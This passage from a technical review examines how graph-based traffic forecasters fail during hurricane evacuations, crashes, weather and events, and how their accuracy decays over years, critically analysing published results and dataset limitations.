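where training on evacuation hours sets W and b. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With g near 1, the ordinary forecast passes through almost unchanged, and with g near 0 it disappears. The second term adds or removes traffic according to the demand inputs alone. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the calculation needs rescaled counts, but an invented example is easier to follow in vehicles. Suppose the ordinary network forecasts 800 vehicles an hour at three in the morning, as on any quiet night. If g is 0.5 and the second term is worth 3,000 vehicles, the new forecast is 0.5 × 800 + 3,000 = 3,400.

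This model had an RMSE of 399.69 and an R² of 0.94 on the evacuation. In the A, B, C comparison, A is therefore 227, B is 1,441 and C is about 400. The error rose by 1,214 vehicles an hour when the regime changed (B − A). Retraining removed 1,041 of that rise, or 86% (B − C). The remaining 173 is a sign that evacuations are harder to forecast (C − A). Taken at face value, these figures mean that the failure came mostly from missing training data.

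The split is much less certain than it appears from these figures. The retrained model had inputs that the ordinary one lacked, such as the hours left before landfall, and Rahman and Hasan did not test retraining without them, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information. They also held back only a tenth of the evacuation data for testing, which is 12 windows, all from one storm.

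Those 12 windows may also overlap with the training data. Two windows that start an hour apart share five of their six target hours. If researchers assign windows to training and testing at random, nearly every hour in the test set is also a target in training, and a network can partly memorize the answers. Rahman and Hasan split the ordinary data at random ten times, which may have made A too low and so exaggerated the sixfold rise. They do not say how they split the evacuation data, but a random split would make C too low as well. The evacuation error before retraining (B) is the most trustworthy figure in the study, because the network had not yet been trained on any evacuation traffic.

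### Hurricane Ian and Facebook movement data

*Network Wide Evacuation Traffic Prediction in a Rapidly Intensifying Hurricane* (Rashid, Rahman and Hasan, 2023) repeated the experiment for Hurricane Ian, when Florida had only two days of evacuation, 26 and 27 September 2022. The study trained the same type of network on traffic from 766 detectors between mid-May and mid-August. It added Facebook data on how many users moved between parts of the state in each eight-hour period. The table gives the RMSE in vehicles per hour.

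| Test | Irma | Ian | Ian, with Facebook data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 227 | 356 | 320 |
| Evacuation, before retraining | 1,441 | 1,084 | 1,053 |
| Evacuation, after retraining | 400 | 514 | 393 |

R² for Ian fell from 0.95 on ordinary days to 0.55 in the evacuation, a severe failure, though milder than in Irma. The road graph reduced the errors but came nowhere near preventing them, and networks without one did worse. Before retraining and without Facebook data, a plain LSTM had an evacuation RMSE of 1,329, and a network that added convolutions over the detectors had 1,181.

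The Facebook data lowered the evacuation error by only 3% before retraining and by 24% after it. This makes sense because, for the ordinary months, the researchers used a fixed baseline of movement for each hour and day of the week. Those months therefore contained no examples of an unusual rise in movement followed by unusual traffic, and the network could not learn the connection until it was trained on the evacuation.

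Even so, the final error of 393 is probably too low. Facebook supplied no data between 7 pm and 3 am, which left two days of 16 hours each. Rashid and colleagues tested on a tenth of the resulting windows, which is at most about three. They shuffled the windows at random in each of ten runs, so the test windows almost certainly overlap with the training windows, whereas for Irma such overlap is merely possible.

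The Facebook inputs also contain information from the future. To obtain hourly values, the researchers divided each eight-hour total in proportion to the traffic that the detectors counted each hour. The value for 5 am therefore depends on movement and traffic up to 11 am, so an operator forecasting at 9 am could not have calculated it.

### Eleven past hurricanes and a new one

In *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes*, Rafi and Hasan (2026) object that both earlier studies, which Hasan co-wrote, retrained their models on part of the evacuation the models then had to forecast. In a real emergency, those data do not exist beforehand, and there may be no time to retrain once they arrive.

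Their study from November 2026 avoids this. It covers 12 hurricanes between 2016 and 2024, with ten consecutive days of hourly traffic for each, running from ordinary days through the evacuation to landfall. The network spans up to 2,412 detectors on five highways. The model again combines graph layers with an LSTM, and rebuilds the graph every hour from the detectors that are still reporting. Its inputs include the evacuation orders and the distance and time to landfall.

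The researchers trained the model on eleven hurricanes, from Hermine in 2016 to Helene in September 2024. They tested it on the two main evacuation days of Hurricane Milton, 7 and 8 October 2024, and used none of Milton's data in training. They also trained a second model on the six hurricanes before Ian and tested it on Ian's two evacuation days.

| Hours ahead | Milton RMSE | Milton R² | Ian RMSE | Ian R² |
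|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280.6 | 0.96 | 257.9 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 396.5 | 0.92 | 358.2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 457.1 | 0.89 | 413.6 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 497.2 | 0.87 | 447.8 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 526.2 | 0.85 | 471.3 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 547.3 | 0.83 | 485.6 | 0.85 |
| All six | 459.8 | 0.89 | 413.2 | 0.89 |

Forecast errors were larger for Milton than for Ian mostly because traffic was heavier. About 5.0 million people were under evacuation orders during Milton, compared with 2.9 million during Ian, and average flow was 1,838 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,561. The overall RMSE was 25% of average flow for Milton and 26% for Ian. Forecasts were less accurate on the main escape routes. For example, the six-hour forecast for northbound I-75 during Milton had an RMSE of 676 and an R² of 0.74.

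These results show that a model trained on past evacuations can generalise to a new one. When Milton arrived, the training data already included Helene, which had struck less than two weeks earlier, and ten other storms on the same roads. The results do not show that a model can generalise from ordinary traffic to an evacuation, which is where forecasting failed in Irma.

Rafi and Hasan also trained six other models on the same eleven hurricanes with the same inputs. The table gives their RMSEs for Milton. "Fixed" and "updated" refer to whether the graph changes as detectors drop out.

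| Model | 1 hour ahead | 6 hours ahead | All six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph only | 505.0 | 627.4 | 592.6 |
| Updated graph only | 515.2 | 622.2 | 582.4 |
| Convolutions only | 404.3 | 620.8 | 551.3 |
| LSTM only | 390.4 | 650.8 | 539.8 |
| Convolutions and LSTM | 327.5 | 603.8 | 509.2 |
| Fixed graph and LSTM | 298.2 | 612.4 | 501.9 |
| Updated graph and LSTM | 280.6 | 547.3 | 459.8 |

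The full model's overall error is 15% below that of the plain LSTM, which has no graph. But the LSTM still had an R² of 0.84 on a hurricane absent from its training data. Much of the accuracy must therefore come from the past evacuations in the training data and from the evacuation inputs. All seven models had both, so the study's results don't show how much each contributed. The study also did not include a persistence forecast or a version of the model trained only on ordinary days.

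To see how many hurricanes a model needs, Rafi and Hasan began with Helene alone and added earlier storms one at a time. Errors for Milton generally fell at first and levelled off after five or six storms, so they conclude that five or six recent hurricanes may be enough. They may be right, but they always added the newest storms first, so the later additions were also the oldest, from years when the detector network was different. Adding the storms in random order would have separated the effect of the number of storms from the effect of their age. The good result for Ian, with only six hurricanes in training, gives their conclusion some independent support.

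Two storms are a small sample, and both struck Florida's west coast. The inputs may also have made the task a little too easy. A real forecast has to use a projected landfall time, so if the researchers used the actual time, their model had information that an operator would not have.

### Why the hurricane errors do not rank the models

The newer model had an RMSE of 459.8 vehicles an hour for Milton, compared with 399.69 for the older model on Irma after retraining. These figures don't show which model is better, because RMSE grows with traffic and the studies used different storms, roads and detectors. The Irma figure also comes from 12 windows of an evacuation that had supplied training data, while the Milton figure covers two full days of a storm that was absent from the model's training data.

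The two studies of Ian are more comparable because they forecast the same two days. The model trained only on ordinary traffic explained 55% of the variation (an R² of 0.55), while the model trained on six earlier hurricanes explained 89%. The latter also had a lower RMSE (413) than the model retrained on Ian without Facebook data (514). This suggests that data from evacuations in other years can substitute for data from the current evacuation. The comparison is loose, because the newer study includes the night hours that the older one left out. Night traffic is usually lighter, which tends to lower the RMSE.

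### Crashes

Unlike an evacuation, a crash affects only a few sensors for an hour or two, and several months of training data may contain thousands of crashes. Crashes are still hard to forecast because they begin without warning and account for a small share of the readings.

In *Spectrally-Regularized Graph Network with Disruption-Aware Training*, Nguyen and Le (2026) matched six months of vehicle counts from the 325 PEMS-BAY sensors with 3,876 incidents from California Highway Patrol logs. They kept the 996 incidents in which traffic fell at least 30% below its usual level, then removed apparent sensor failures, which left 852. The models forecast the half hour in which each incident began, using only readings from before the incident. The table gives the RMSE on a normalised scale for seven of the eleven models.

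| Model | Standard test | Incidents | Rise | Incidents, worst-hit fifth of sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 0.300 | 0.666 | 122% | 1.045 |
| D2STGNN | 0.309 | 0.705 | 128% | 1.186 |
| DCRNN | 0.311 | 0.685 | 120% | 1.085 |
| SRGNet (their own) | 0.312 | 0.675 | 116% | 0.987 |
| STAEformer | 0.320 | 0.796 | 149% | 1.409 |
| Historical average | 0.424 | 1.019 | 140% | 1.849 |
| STGCN | 0.531 | 1.629 | 207% | 2.418 |

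Errors more than doubled for every model shown, and at the worst-hit sensors they were about one and a half times larger again. Most of this increase can't fairly be blamed on the models, because their input contained no warning of the crashes. Selecting incidents by the size of the drop also guarantees large errors for any method that predicts normal traffic, which is why the historical average does so badly.

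A second test is fairer because the input includes the beginning of the drop. Graph WaveNet's error was 0.688 and SRGNet's was 0.705, both slightly higher than in the first test. The two tests used somewhat different sets of incidents, so the small increases may not be meaningful, but including the early part of a disruption in the input clearly did not help these networks much.

SRGNet's "disruption-aware training" was meant to prepare it for such drops. In 30% of training steps, the method picks a tenth of the sensors and multiplies the second half of their input readings by a number between 0.3 and 0.8. Removing this step left the incident RMSE unchanged at 0.703. The simplest version of the network, without any of the added components, had a lower incident RMSE than the full one, at 0.677.

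The null result has two likely causes. First, Nguyen and Le checked the effect only on the test in which the input contains no drop, where training on drops can help little. Second, the method leaves the target unchanged, so the network learns that traffic continues as if nothing had happened after a sudden drop, whereas traffic stays low after a real crash. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this version of artificial disruptions, but weak evidence against them in general.

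Errors rise less when the test includes milder crashes. In *Towards Resilient Transportation*, Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) added accident records to road speeds from Tokyo and to vehicle counts from San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Their model, ConFormer, takes these records as input and passes their influence along the road graph. They tested it with and without the records. The table gives the MAE, in units of speed for Tokyo and in vehicles per 15 minutes for California.

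| Region | General test | Accidents, with records | Accidents, without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 6.37 | 8.98 | 10.97 |
| San Diego | 16.75 | 22.36 | 23.27 |
| Bay Area | 19.82 | 26.95 | 28.17 |

Even with the records, ConFormer's errors were 33% to 41% higher during accidents than in the general test. The model had trained on accidents and its inputs showed when one was under way, so much of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the task (C − A). The records lowered errors during accidents by 18% in Tokyo but by only about 4% in California. In a separate test on lane restrictions and road closures in Tokyo, information about the restriction cut the error from 10.64 to 9.18.

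Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting*, also found that details of an incident help only a little. Their model forecast traffic in three Californian counties just after new incidents, using each incident's type, description and location. Without the type and description, its MAE rose by 1% to 4%. The model still had the location, which may provide most of the useful information.

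Fan and colleagues include a persistence forecast, which most of the other studies lack. Over an hour in Contra Costa County, persistence had an average MAE of 19.15 vehicles per five minutes. Two of the ten existing graph-based networks did worse, STGCN at 19.71 and DGCRN at 20.39, although both were trained on incident data. In the other two counties every network beat persistence. The researchers' own model had an error about a third lower than persistence in all three counties.

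### Storms, festivals and other events

Ordinary bad weather changes traffic much less than an evacuation does. *Beyond Sunny Skies* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined private car trips in the Chinese city of Xi'an over one winter. Daily volume averaged 10,080 on dry days and 9,331 on days with more than 1 mm of precipitation, a fall of 7%, though there were only eight of these wet days. Each centimetre of snow was associated with a drop of about 5.6%. A model that ignored the weather would be off by a few per cent on most wet days.

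City-wide averages hide larger local changes, however. Districts with many transport facilities lost about 2.2% of their traffic per millimetre of precipitation, nearly twice as much as districts with few. *WED-Net* (Hong, Chang and Zhou, 2026) shows that a rainstorm in New York on Tuesday 14 March reduced taxi trips all day compared with the Tuesdays before and after. In one district, trips fell to the level of another that was normally much quieter. The paper also notes that a sudden shower can increase demand for taxis, while a severe storm forecast in advance reduces it. A model that has learned from showers may therefore adjust its forecasts in the wrong direction in a storm.

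Xiao and colleagues use a large language model to turn descriptions of the weather, holidays and each district's buildings into inputs for a graph-based forecaster. Across three cities, its MAE was on average 11.82% lower than the best competing model's.

Planned events are easier in one respect, because operators know the time and place in advance. *SeMob* (2025) tested forecasters on traffic sensors within 3 km of public events and found that conventional models were less accurate closer to the venue and the time of the event. Adding text about the event lowered the MAE by up to 13.92% compared with the best conventional model.

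*Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM, the general-purpose forecasters from the weekend comparison, on pedestrian flow at the SAIL 2025 event. Neither model uses a graph or was trained on the event. Their forecasts were reliable up to about 30 minutes ahead. Giving Chronos-2 a longer history of readings consistently improved its forecasts, while adding the date and hour helped only a little.

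## Does accuracy hold up when a model is used a year after training?

Most graph-based forecasters lose accuracy within a year, but the size of the loss varies widely between studies. In one benchmark, several forecasters' errors on California traffic had more than doubled a year after training, while a simple network that treats every sensor alike did about as well as before. Later studies of Californian motorways found much smaller losses, even after five years, which casts some doubt on the largest figures.

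Standard datasets are too short to show whether accuracy holds up a year after training. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* that the common ones cover only a few months. LargeST is an exception, covering five years.

### Six datasets, each tested in two years

Wang and colleagues built ST-OOD (for "spatiotemporal out-of-distribution"), a benchmark of six urban datasets. Models train and tune on the first 80% of a period, then forecast the last 20% and the same dates a year later, which keeps the season fixed. The test runs from 20 October to 31 December for the four hourly datasets. The two road datasets have readings every five minutes and shorter tests, from 13 to 31 May for New York speeds and from 19 to 31 August for Californian vehicle counts.

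The paper's text and tables disagree about some of the years. The text dates the bike trips to 2013 and 2014, but the table dates them to 2019 and 2020. The table is probably right, since the record in the text supposedly starts in January 2013 and Chicago's bike-share scheme didn't open until the middle of that year. For the Californian counts, the text gives 2016 and 2017, while the table lists 2017 and 2018 as the test years. The text is more plausible in this case, because a companion study by the same researchers uses 2016 data for training and 2017 data for testing, from the same 170 detectors.

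The benchmark compares 13 forecasters. Graph WaveNet combines a fixed graph like STGCN's with a learned one. STAEformer has no explicit graph and relates sensors through attention. STID, a simpler model, feeds each sensor's recent readings, the time and a node embedding into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. The node embedding is a vector of learned numbers that identifies the sensor. The model listed as "MLP" is STID without the node embeddings, so it applies the same rule at every sensor. Each cell below gives the MAE in the training year and then in the later year, in the dataset's units.

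| Dataset | Years | MLP | STID | Graph WaveNet | STAEformer | STGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle counts, California | 2016, 2017 | 16.07 → 16.23 | 14.27 → 36.76 | 14.66 → 25.41 | 13.52 → 31.39 | 15.76 → 69.17 |
| Traffic speeds, New York | 2019, 2020 | 5.26 → 4.47 | 4.65 → 6.19 | 4.77 → 6.79 | 4.70 → 6.15 | 4.68 → 7.46 |
| Pedestrians, Zurich | 2019, 2020 | 33.36 → 36.39 | 27.85 → 38.54 | 29.98 → 48.53 | 28.65 → 41.85 | 32.32 → 54.53 |
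| Bike trips, Chicago | 2019, 2020 | 1.37 → 1.92 | 1.30 → 1.91 | 1.29 → 2.04 | 1.32 → 2.14 | 1.30 → 2.08 |
| Calls to city services, New York | 2019, 2020 | 2.19 → 2.69 | 2.09 → 2.61 | 2.06 → 2.60 | 2.09 → 2.64 | 2.10 → 2.61 |

On the sixth dataset, Chicago taxi trips in 2013 and 2014, STID went from 13.73 to 19.74 and the MLP from 16.47 to 22.22.

The MLP is the least accurate of the five models on every dataset in the table in the training year, but a year later it is the most accurate on vehicle counts, speeds and pedestrians. The contrast between the two years is greatest on the Californian counts, where STGCN's error more than quadruples and its average percentage error rises from 10% to 81%.

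Like the MLP, an LSTM and WaveNet, the temporal network on which Graph WaveNet builds, held up there. The LSTM's error rose from 16.47 vehicles in 2016 to 16.84 in 2017, and WaveNet's rose from 16.39 to 16.73. Adding a graph to WaveNet therefore lowered the error by about 1.7 vehicles in 2016 but raised it by about 8.7 in 2017.

In Wang and colleagues' table, the MLP, the LSTM and WaveNet all did better on New York speeds in 2020 than in 2019, although they write that every model did significantly worse in the later year. The table correctly gives the average rise in RMSE on those speeds as 20.60%, since the individual RMSEs imply a rise of about 20%. The text gives 40.06%, which is the table's figure for calls to city services.

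### Telling a harder year from an outdated model

ST-OOD reports error for A (trained and tested in the first year) and B (trained in the first year, tested in the second), but not for C (trained and tested in the second year). The MLP's second-year error gives a rough upper bound on the error for C, because a good model trained on that year's data should do at least as well on it as an MLP trained the year before.

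On the New York speed data, the MLP's error fell by 15% between May 2019 and May 2020, which suggests that traffic became easier to forecast during the pandemic, but STID's error rose by a third. B − A for STID is 1.54, but B − C is at least 6.19 − 4.47 = 1.72. As with weekends, a model trained on the old conditions can do worse on new ones even when the new ones are easier to forecast.

The same calculation puts STID's loss on the Californian counts at 20 vehicles per five minutes or more. It can't isolate a loss for calls to city services, because every model's error rose by about 0.5, including the MLP's. Either 2020 was harder to forecast or the change hurt all the models equally. The results for bike trips are similar, with error rising by 0.55 for the MLP and 0.61 for STID, though the graph-based models did somewhat worse.

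Wang and colleagues also measured how the data themselves changed across years, both in the shape of the daily curve at each place and, using Kendall's τ, in how neighbouring places rank against each other. City-service calls and taxi trips changed mainly in their daily curves, while the other four datasets changed mainly in the relations between places. This fits the errors fairly well, since the MLP ignores those relations and did best on three of those four datasets.

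### What node embeddings gain and cost

The MLP is STID without node embeddings, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the embeddings. On the Californian counts, removing them cut the later-year MAE from 36.76 to 16.23. But in the training year, removing them raised the MAE by about 13% on both road datasets, 20% on pedestrians and taxi trips, and 5% on the other two.

On later data, removing the embeddings was a clear improvement only on the two road datasets. On taxi trips, the MLP was still 13% worse than STID in 2014. On pedestrians in 2020, it had a lower MAE than STID (36.39 against 38.54) but a higher RMSE (63.10 against 61.02), so its errors were smaller on average but included some larger misses.

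Dropout, a gentler option, sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Wang and colleagues applied it to STID's node embeddings at rates from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.05. On the Californian counts, a moderate rate cut the later-year RMSE from about 54 to 24. They write that same-year performance "improved by only 3 points", but the context implies that it got worse, which would mean the RMSE rose from about 23 to 26. Removing the embeddings gave an RMSE of 26 in the same year (2016) and 28 a year later (2017). Dropout thus seems to have raised the same-year error about as much as removal did, but with a somewhat lower error a year later.

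On New York speeds, dropout barely reduced STID's accuracy in 2019 and lowered its 2020 RMSE by about 1, from 9.43. STID was still less accurate than the MLP, which had an RMSE of 7.66. Dropout also helped Graph WaveNet on both road datasets, and it barely reduced same-year accuracy on the Californian counts.

An operator has to choose the dropout rate before the later year arrives, but the experiment compares rates by their errors in that year. A rate that works on one dataset may be too low or too high for another, and the paper offers no rule for choosing one in advance.

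The accuracy an operator loses by choosing a simple model also depends on the dataset. Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated linear forecasters that use only each place's own history in *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*. Graph networks' apparent advantage shrank considerably on several benchmarks. On others the linear forecasters were more accurate, so an operator who chose one would lose no accuracy even in the year of training.

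### Is the Californian loss too large to be real?

The largest loss in ST-OOD occurred between August 2016 and August 2017, so the pandemic did not cause it. The companion study, *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), covers four Californian benchmarks of vehicle counts and tests none of them in 2020. PEMS08 uses the same 170 detectors as the Californian counts in ST-OOD. AGCRN and MTGNN infer their graphs from node embeddings.

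| Dataset | Years | Graph WaveNet | AGCRN | MTGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 2018, 2019 | 14.37 → 16.14 | 15.41 → 18.87 | 15.26 → 18.88 |
| PEMS04 | 2018, 2019 | 18.53 → 33.16 | 19.24 → 45.64 | 19.93 → 48.08 |
| PEMS07 | 2017, 2018 | 20.10 → 33.52 | 21.69 → 56.17 | 21.92 → 52.36 |
| PEMS08 | 2016, 2017 | 14.55 → 34.86 | 14.90 → 48.57 | 14.70 → 47.00 |

Errors at least doubled in most cases on the last three datasets but rose by only 12% to 24% on PEMS03. An LSTM's error again changed little, rising from 23.42 to 24.26 on PEMS04. The graph networks were much more accurate than the LSTM in the first year but fell well behind it in the second.

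The exact figures are uncertain. Graph WaveNet's later-year error on PEMS08 is 34.86 here but 25.41 in ST-OOD, although its same-year errors in the two studies are almost identical. The companion study also lists the same three later-year scores, to two decimal places, for STAEformer on PEMS04 and PEMS07, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to changes in how places relate to each other, such as a new road or shopping centre would cause. They may be right, but it would be surprising for ordinary development to double or quadruple the error on three motorway networks within a year and barely affect a fourth.

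A more mundane possibility is that some sensors did not match between the two years. If column 40 of the data is one detector in 2016 and a different one in 2017, a model with a node embedding for column 40 will apply what it learned from the wrong detector. A model with a fixed graph, such as STGCN, will mix readings from places that aren't neighbours. An MLP or LSTM that treats all sensors alike will be unaffected. These effects match the observed pattern. Kendall's τ would not reveal the mismatch, because a mismatch would also make the relations between neighbours appear to have changed.

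A comparison with models trained on other networks adds to the suspicion. In *Generalizable Spatio-Temporal Forecasting Beyond the Closed-World Setting*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested STD-PLM, a forecaster built on a pretrained language model, on PEMS08 after training it on each of the other three networks. Its MAE was between 22.86 and 26.64, compared with 13.30 when it was trained on PEMS08 itself. STAEformer, trained on PEMS08, had an error of about 32 on the same network a year later. By these figures, waiting a year increased error more than moving to another part of California.

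This does not prove that the sensors were mismatched, since the two models differ and Wang and colleagues state that they used identical sensors in both years. But Guo and colleagues note that the usual releases of these datasets lack sensor coordinates, which makes the matching hard for others to check. The results are good evidence that models with sensor-specific parameters are fragile, but weak evidence of how fast traffic itself changes in a normal year.

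### Models trained before the pandemic

Four of ST-OOD's six datasets have their later test in 2020, so their drops in accuracy reflect both a year of ordinary change and the pandemic. The distinction matters because, as the position paper *Spatio-Temporal Foundation Models* (2025) notes, retraining on recent data can keep up with gradual change, but a sudden change leaves a gap between the most recent data and the new conditions.

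The companion study helps separate the two for New York because it tests models trained on 2019 speeds in each of the next three years.

| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.77 | 6.79 | 7.41 | 5.99 |
| LSTM | 5.19 | 4.50 | 6.07 | 5.54 |
| Difference | −0.42 | 2.29 | 1.34 | 0.45 |

Graph WaveNet's disadvantage was largest in 2020 and had mostly disappeared by 2022. Gradual change should have made it grow each year, so much of the 2020 loss probably came from pandemic traffic, and some of the accuracy returned as the city recovered. The recovery in accuracy also makes mismatched sensors an unlikely explanation for the loss in New York.

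The core task of Traffic4cast 2021, a forecasting competition, was to generalise from 2019 data to traffic recorded during the pandemic in 2020, with forecasts from five minutes to an hour ahead (*A Graph-based U-Net Model for Predicting Traffic in unseen Cities*, 2022). *Solving Traffic4Cast Competition with U-Net and Temporal Domain Adaptation* (2021), which describes the third-placed entry, calls the pandemic shift the main difficulty. However, a ranking based only on 2020 traffic can't show how much accuracy any entry lost between 2019 and 2020.

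Studies outside graph-based forecasting provide clearer numbers. *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark* (2023) compared travel-demand models that were trained once with models that kept training on new data. It measured error by taking the arctangent of each percentage error, so that errors on tiny counts don't dominate and a 100% error counts as 0.79. In stable conditions, the best model had an error of 0.08. Under COVID-19, error rose by an average of 0.75 for single-output models trained once and by 0.119 for the best continually trained model. Every model's error jumped at the start of the pandemic, and the continually trained models took a few months to recover.

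Electricity forecasting shows a trade-off similar to the one between STID and the MLP. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) trained networks on data from 2009 to 2018 and tested them on 2020. Most did worse than in the 2019 test, especially in spring and summer, despite having an extra year of training data. A temporal convolutional network lost the least accuracy. It had also fitted the 2019 data less closely than the others, which the paper suggests limited the loss.

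Models of individual movement lost much more accuracy over time when they relied only on personal habits. *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (2024) trained models on people's movements up to 11 March 2020 and tested them over the next five months. A prediction counted as correct if the person's next location was among the model's top five guesses. The model based on each person's own history lost 44.16% of its accuracy by the final month. A model based on everyone's combined movements lost 4.51%, and a mixture of the two lost 5.32%. A personal history, like a node embedding, describes one person or place in detail, and both seem to go out of date faster than knowledge shared across all people or places. It is encouraging that the mixture kept the individual information without losing as much accuracy as the personal model.

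### Models left unchanged for five years or longer

Guo and colleagues trained three forecasters on vehicle counts from July and August 2011 in one Californian district, then tested them without updates on the same weeks of each year to 2017. The forecasters were STD-PLM; STOP, which was designed to withstand distribution shift; and VaryST, the team's own model, which describes each sensor by its previous week of readings instead of using node embeddings.

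| Test year | STD-PLM | STOP | VaryST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 11.96 | 12.34 | 10.64 |
| 2012 | 13.54 | 11.86 | 9.97 |
| 2013 | 14.24 | 12.27 | 10.01 |
| 2014 | 14.62 | 13.24 | 10.61 |
| 2015 | 14.32 | 12.99 | 10.55 |
| 2016 | 13.89 | 13.19 | 10.30 |
| 2017 | 15.81 | 14.51 | 11.51 |

After six years, MAE had risen by 32% for STD-PLM, 18% for STOP and 8% for VaryST. Even STD-PLM's rise is far smaller than most of the one-year losses in accuracy on PEMS04, PEMS07 and PEMS08. STOP and VaryST were both more accurate in 2012 than in 2011, so 2012 was probably an easier year to forecast. If so, STD-PLM's 13% rise in that year likely understates how much accuracy it had lost.

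This test also lacks a comparison with models retrained each year. The network grew from 655 to 871 sensors, so the later averages include places that were absent in 2011. If those places were harder or easier to forecast than the original ones, part of the change in error comes from them rather than from the model's age.

*EvoST* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) supplies the missing control by comparing STAEformer models trained five years before the test with STAEformer models trained in the test year. Over twelve combinations of Californian region and year, the older models' MAE was 17.7% higher (B − C as a share of C), or about 3% a year if the gap grew evenly.

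All the models in that comparison had a calibrator, a small adjustment for each sensor that is updated using recent forecasts once their outcomes are known. The calibrator probably corrects some of an old model's errors, so without one it might trail by more than 17.7%.

The researchers then refitted only the node embeddings on recent data and left the rest of each old model unchanged. The gap fell from 17.7% to 2.5%, almost as low as after retraining every parameter on the same data. The same step recovered 88% of the accuracy lost over five years for Graph WaveNet and 67% for STID. It also worked about as well on STAEformer models up to fifteen years old.

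This supports the main lesson of the ST-OOD ablation with much better controls, because Yin and colleagues tracked sensors by their station numbers. What a network learns about traffic in general seems to last for many years, unlike what it learns about a particular sensor.

Some of the 17.7% may still come from sensors installed after the old models were trained, which had no embedding of their own in those models. But new sensors seem to do little harm to forecasts for the old ones. In two Californian districts, Yin, Xue and colleagues compared training on the growing network with training on a fixed set of sensors. For sensors present in every year from 2018 to 2025, the average error differed by less than 1%.

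## Why are data on disasters and other rare regimes hard to collect?

Evacuations are rare, last only a few days and disrupt the equipment that records them. Researchers discard some of the remaining readings as faulty. They also have to work out from scattered sources when and where officials ordered people to leave. Everyday incidents are much better recorded, but few of them disturb traffic severely.

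### Few events, each a few days long

Rahman and Hasan had only 120 hours of evacuation traffic for Hurricane Irma, or one hour for every 18 hours of ordinary traffic. They say evacuations usually last two to five days, while Rafi and Hasan say one to five. Even the 12 hurricanes in the newer study therefore provide at most 60 days of evacuation traffic, collected over nine hurricane seasons.

Disasters seldom recur in the same place. *HEvOD* (Anand, Alemazkoor and Shafiee-Jood, 2024) is a database of US evacuation orders from 2014 to 2022. Of the 161 tropical cyclones that formed in the Atlantic in those years, 70 became hurricanes and 27 threatened the United States enough for a governor to declare a state of emergency. Only 17 counties issued four or more mandatory evacuation orders. A county with four averaged one about every 27 months, so a few months of traffic data would usually include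 none.

The common benchmarks cover only a few months. METR-LA's 122 days and PEMS-BAY's 151 all fall between January and June, so neither includes autumn, the season when California had the Kincade, Glass and Silverado wildfires of 2019 and 2020. Another benchmark, PEMS-D7(m), contains only weekdays (*Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training*, 2025), so it can't be used to test forecasts even for weekends.

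Traffic incidents are plentiful compared with disasters. *TraffiDent* holds 1,441,904 incident records from three years in California. But 95% of incidents last two hours or less, and some, such as car fires and crashes without injuries, may barely change the traffic. *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) matched 2,777 accidents to the PEMS-BAY speeds and found that most had a mild effect. A training set can therefore include thousands of crashes but few that severely disrupt traffic.

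### Detectors that fail or miscount

Power cuts, rain and flooding can take traffic detectors offline. From 6 to 9 October 2024, as Hurricane Milton approached, 32.6% to 34.5% of the hourly detector records in Rafi and Hasan's road graph were missing. On 10 October, which the study lists as landfall day, 51.6% were missing.

The storm probably caused only part of the loss. The graph combines detectors from all 12 hurricanes, and some of the older ones may have been permanently out of service by 2024. Detectors that failed the researchers' quality checks also count as missing. Before landfall, the share of missing detectors stayed near one third, which fits a permanent gap. The jump of 17 to 19 percentage points on landfall day is therefore better evidence of storm damage.

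When a detector drops out, Rafi and Hasan link its neighbours directly. If three detectors stand two miles apart and the middle one fails, the graph joins the outer two with a distance of four miles. To test this, they hid up to five detectors upstream of one detector on I-4 for the full six hours of input. The percentage error at that detector rose only from 18.83% to 19.14%, so missing inputs did little harm, at least there. Missing outcomes are a more serious problem, because nobody can score a forecast for a detector that recorded nothing, and an error calculated for landfall day would therefore leave out half the network.

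Working detectors also miscount. Radar detectors sometimes miss vehicles in stop-and-go traffic. During Hurricane Milton, Florida opened the left shoulders of northbound I-75 and eastbound I-4 to traffic, but the detectors were not set up to count vehicles there. An open shoulder can raise a road's capacity by about 25%, so with every lane full, the detectors would miss about a fifth of the vehicles. This undercount affects the main evacuation routes when they are busiest, and it distorts both the training data and the "true" values used to score a model.

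### What cleaning can remove

Raw counts need some cleaning. During Irma, a few readings implied nearly 25,000 vehicles an hour in a single lane, or seven a second. Rafi and Hasan removed a detector from a hurricane's data if it met any of these conditions:

| Condition | Likely fault | Genuine data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20% of volume or speed readings missing | Unreliable equipment | Evacuation readings from a detector that failed later |
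| Over 40% of volume or speed readings zero | Failure to detect vehicles | Roads that emptied once residents had left |
| Readings above 2,500 vehicles per hour per lane | Impossible counts | The detector's readings from every other hour |
| Flow below one vehicle per hour | Traffic too sparse to be useful | Roads that were closed or deserted near landfall |

Each hurricane has ten days of hourly data, or 240 readings per detector, so the first rule allows 48 missing readings. If a detector worked throughout the evacuation but returned blanks for the last 49 hours, the rule would discard all its readings, including those from the evacuation.

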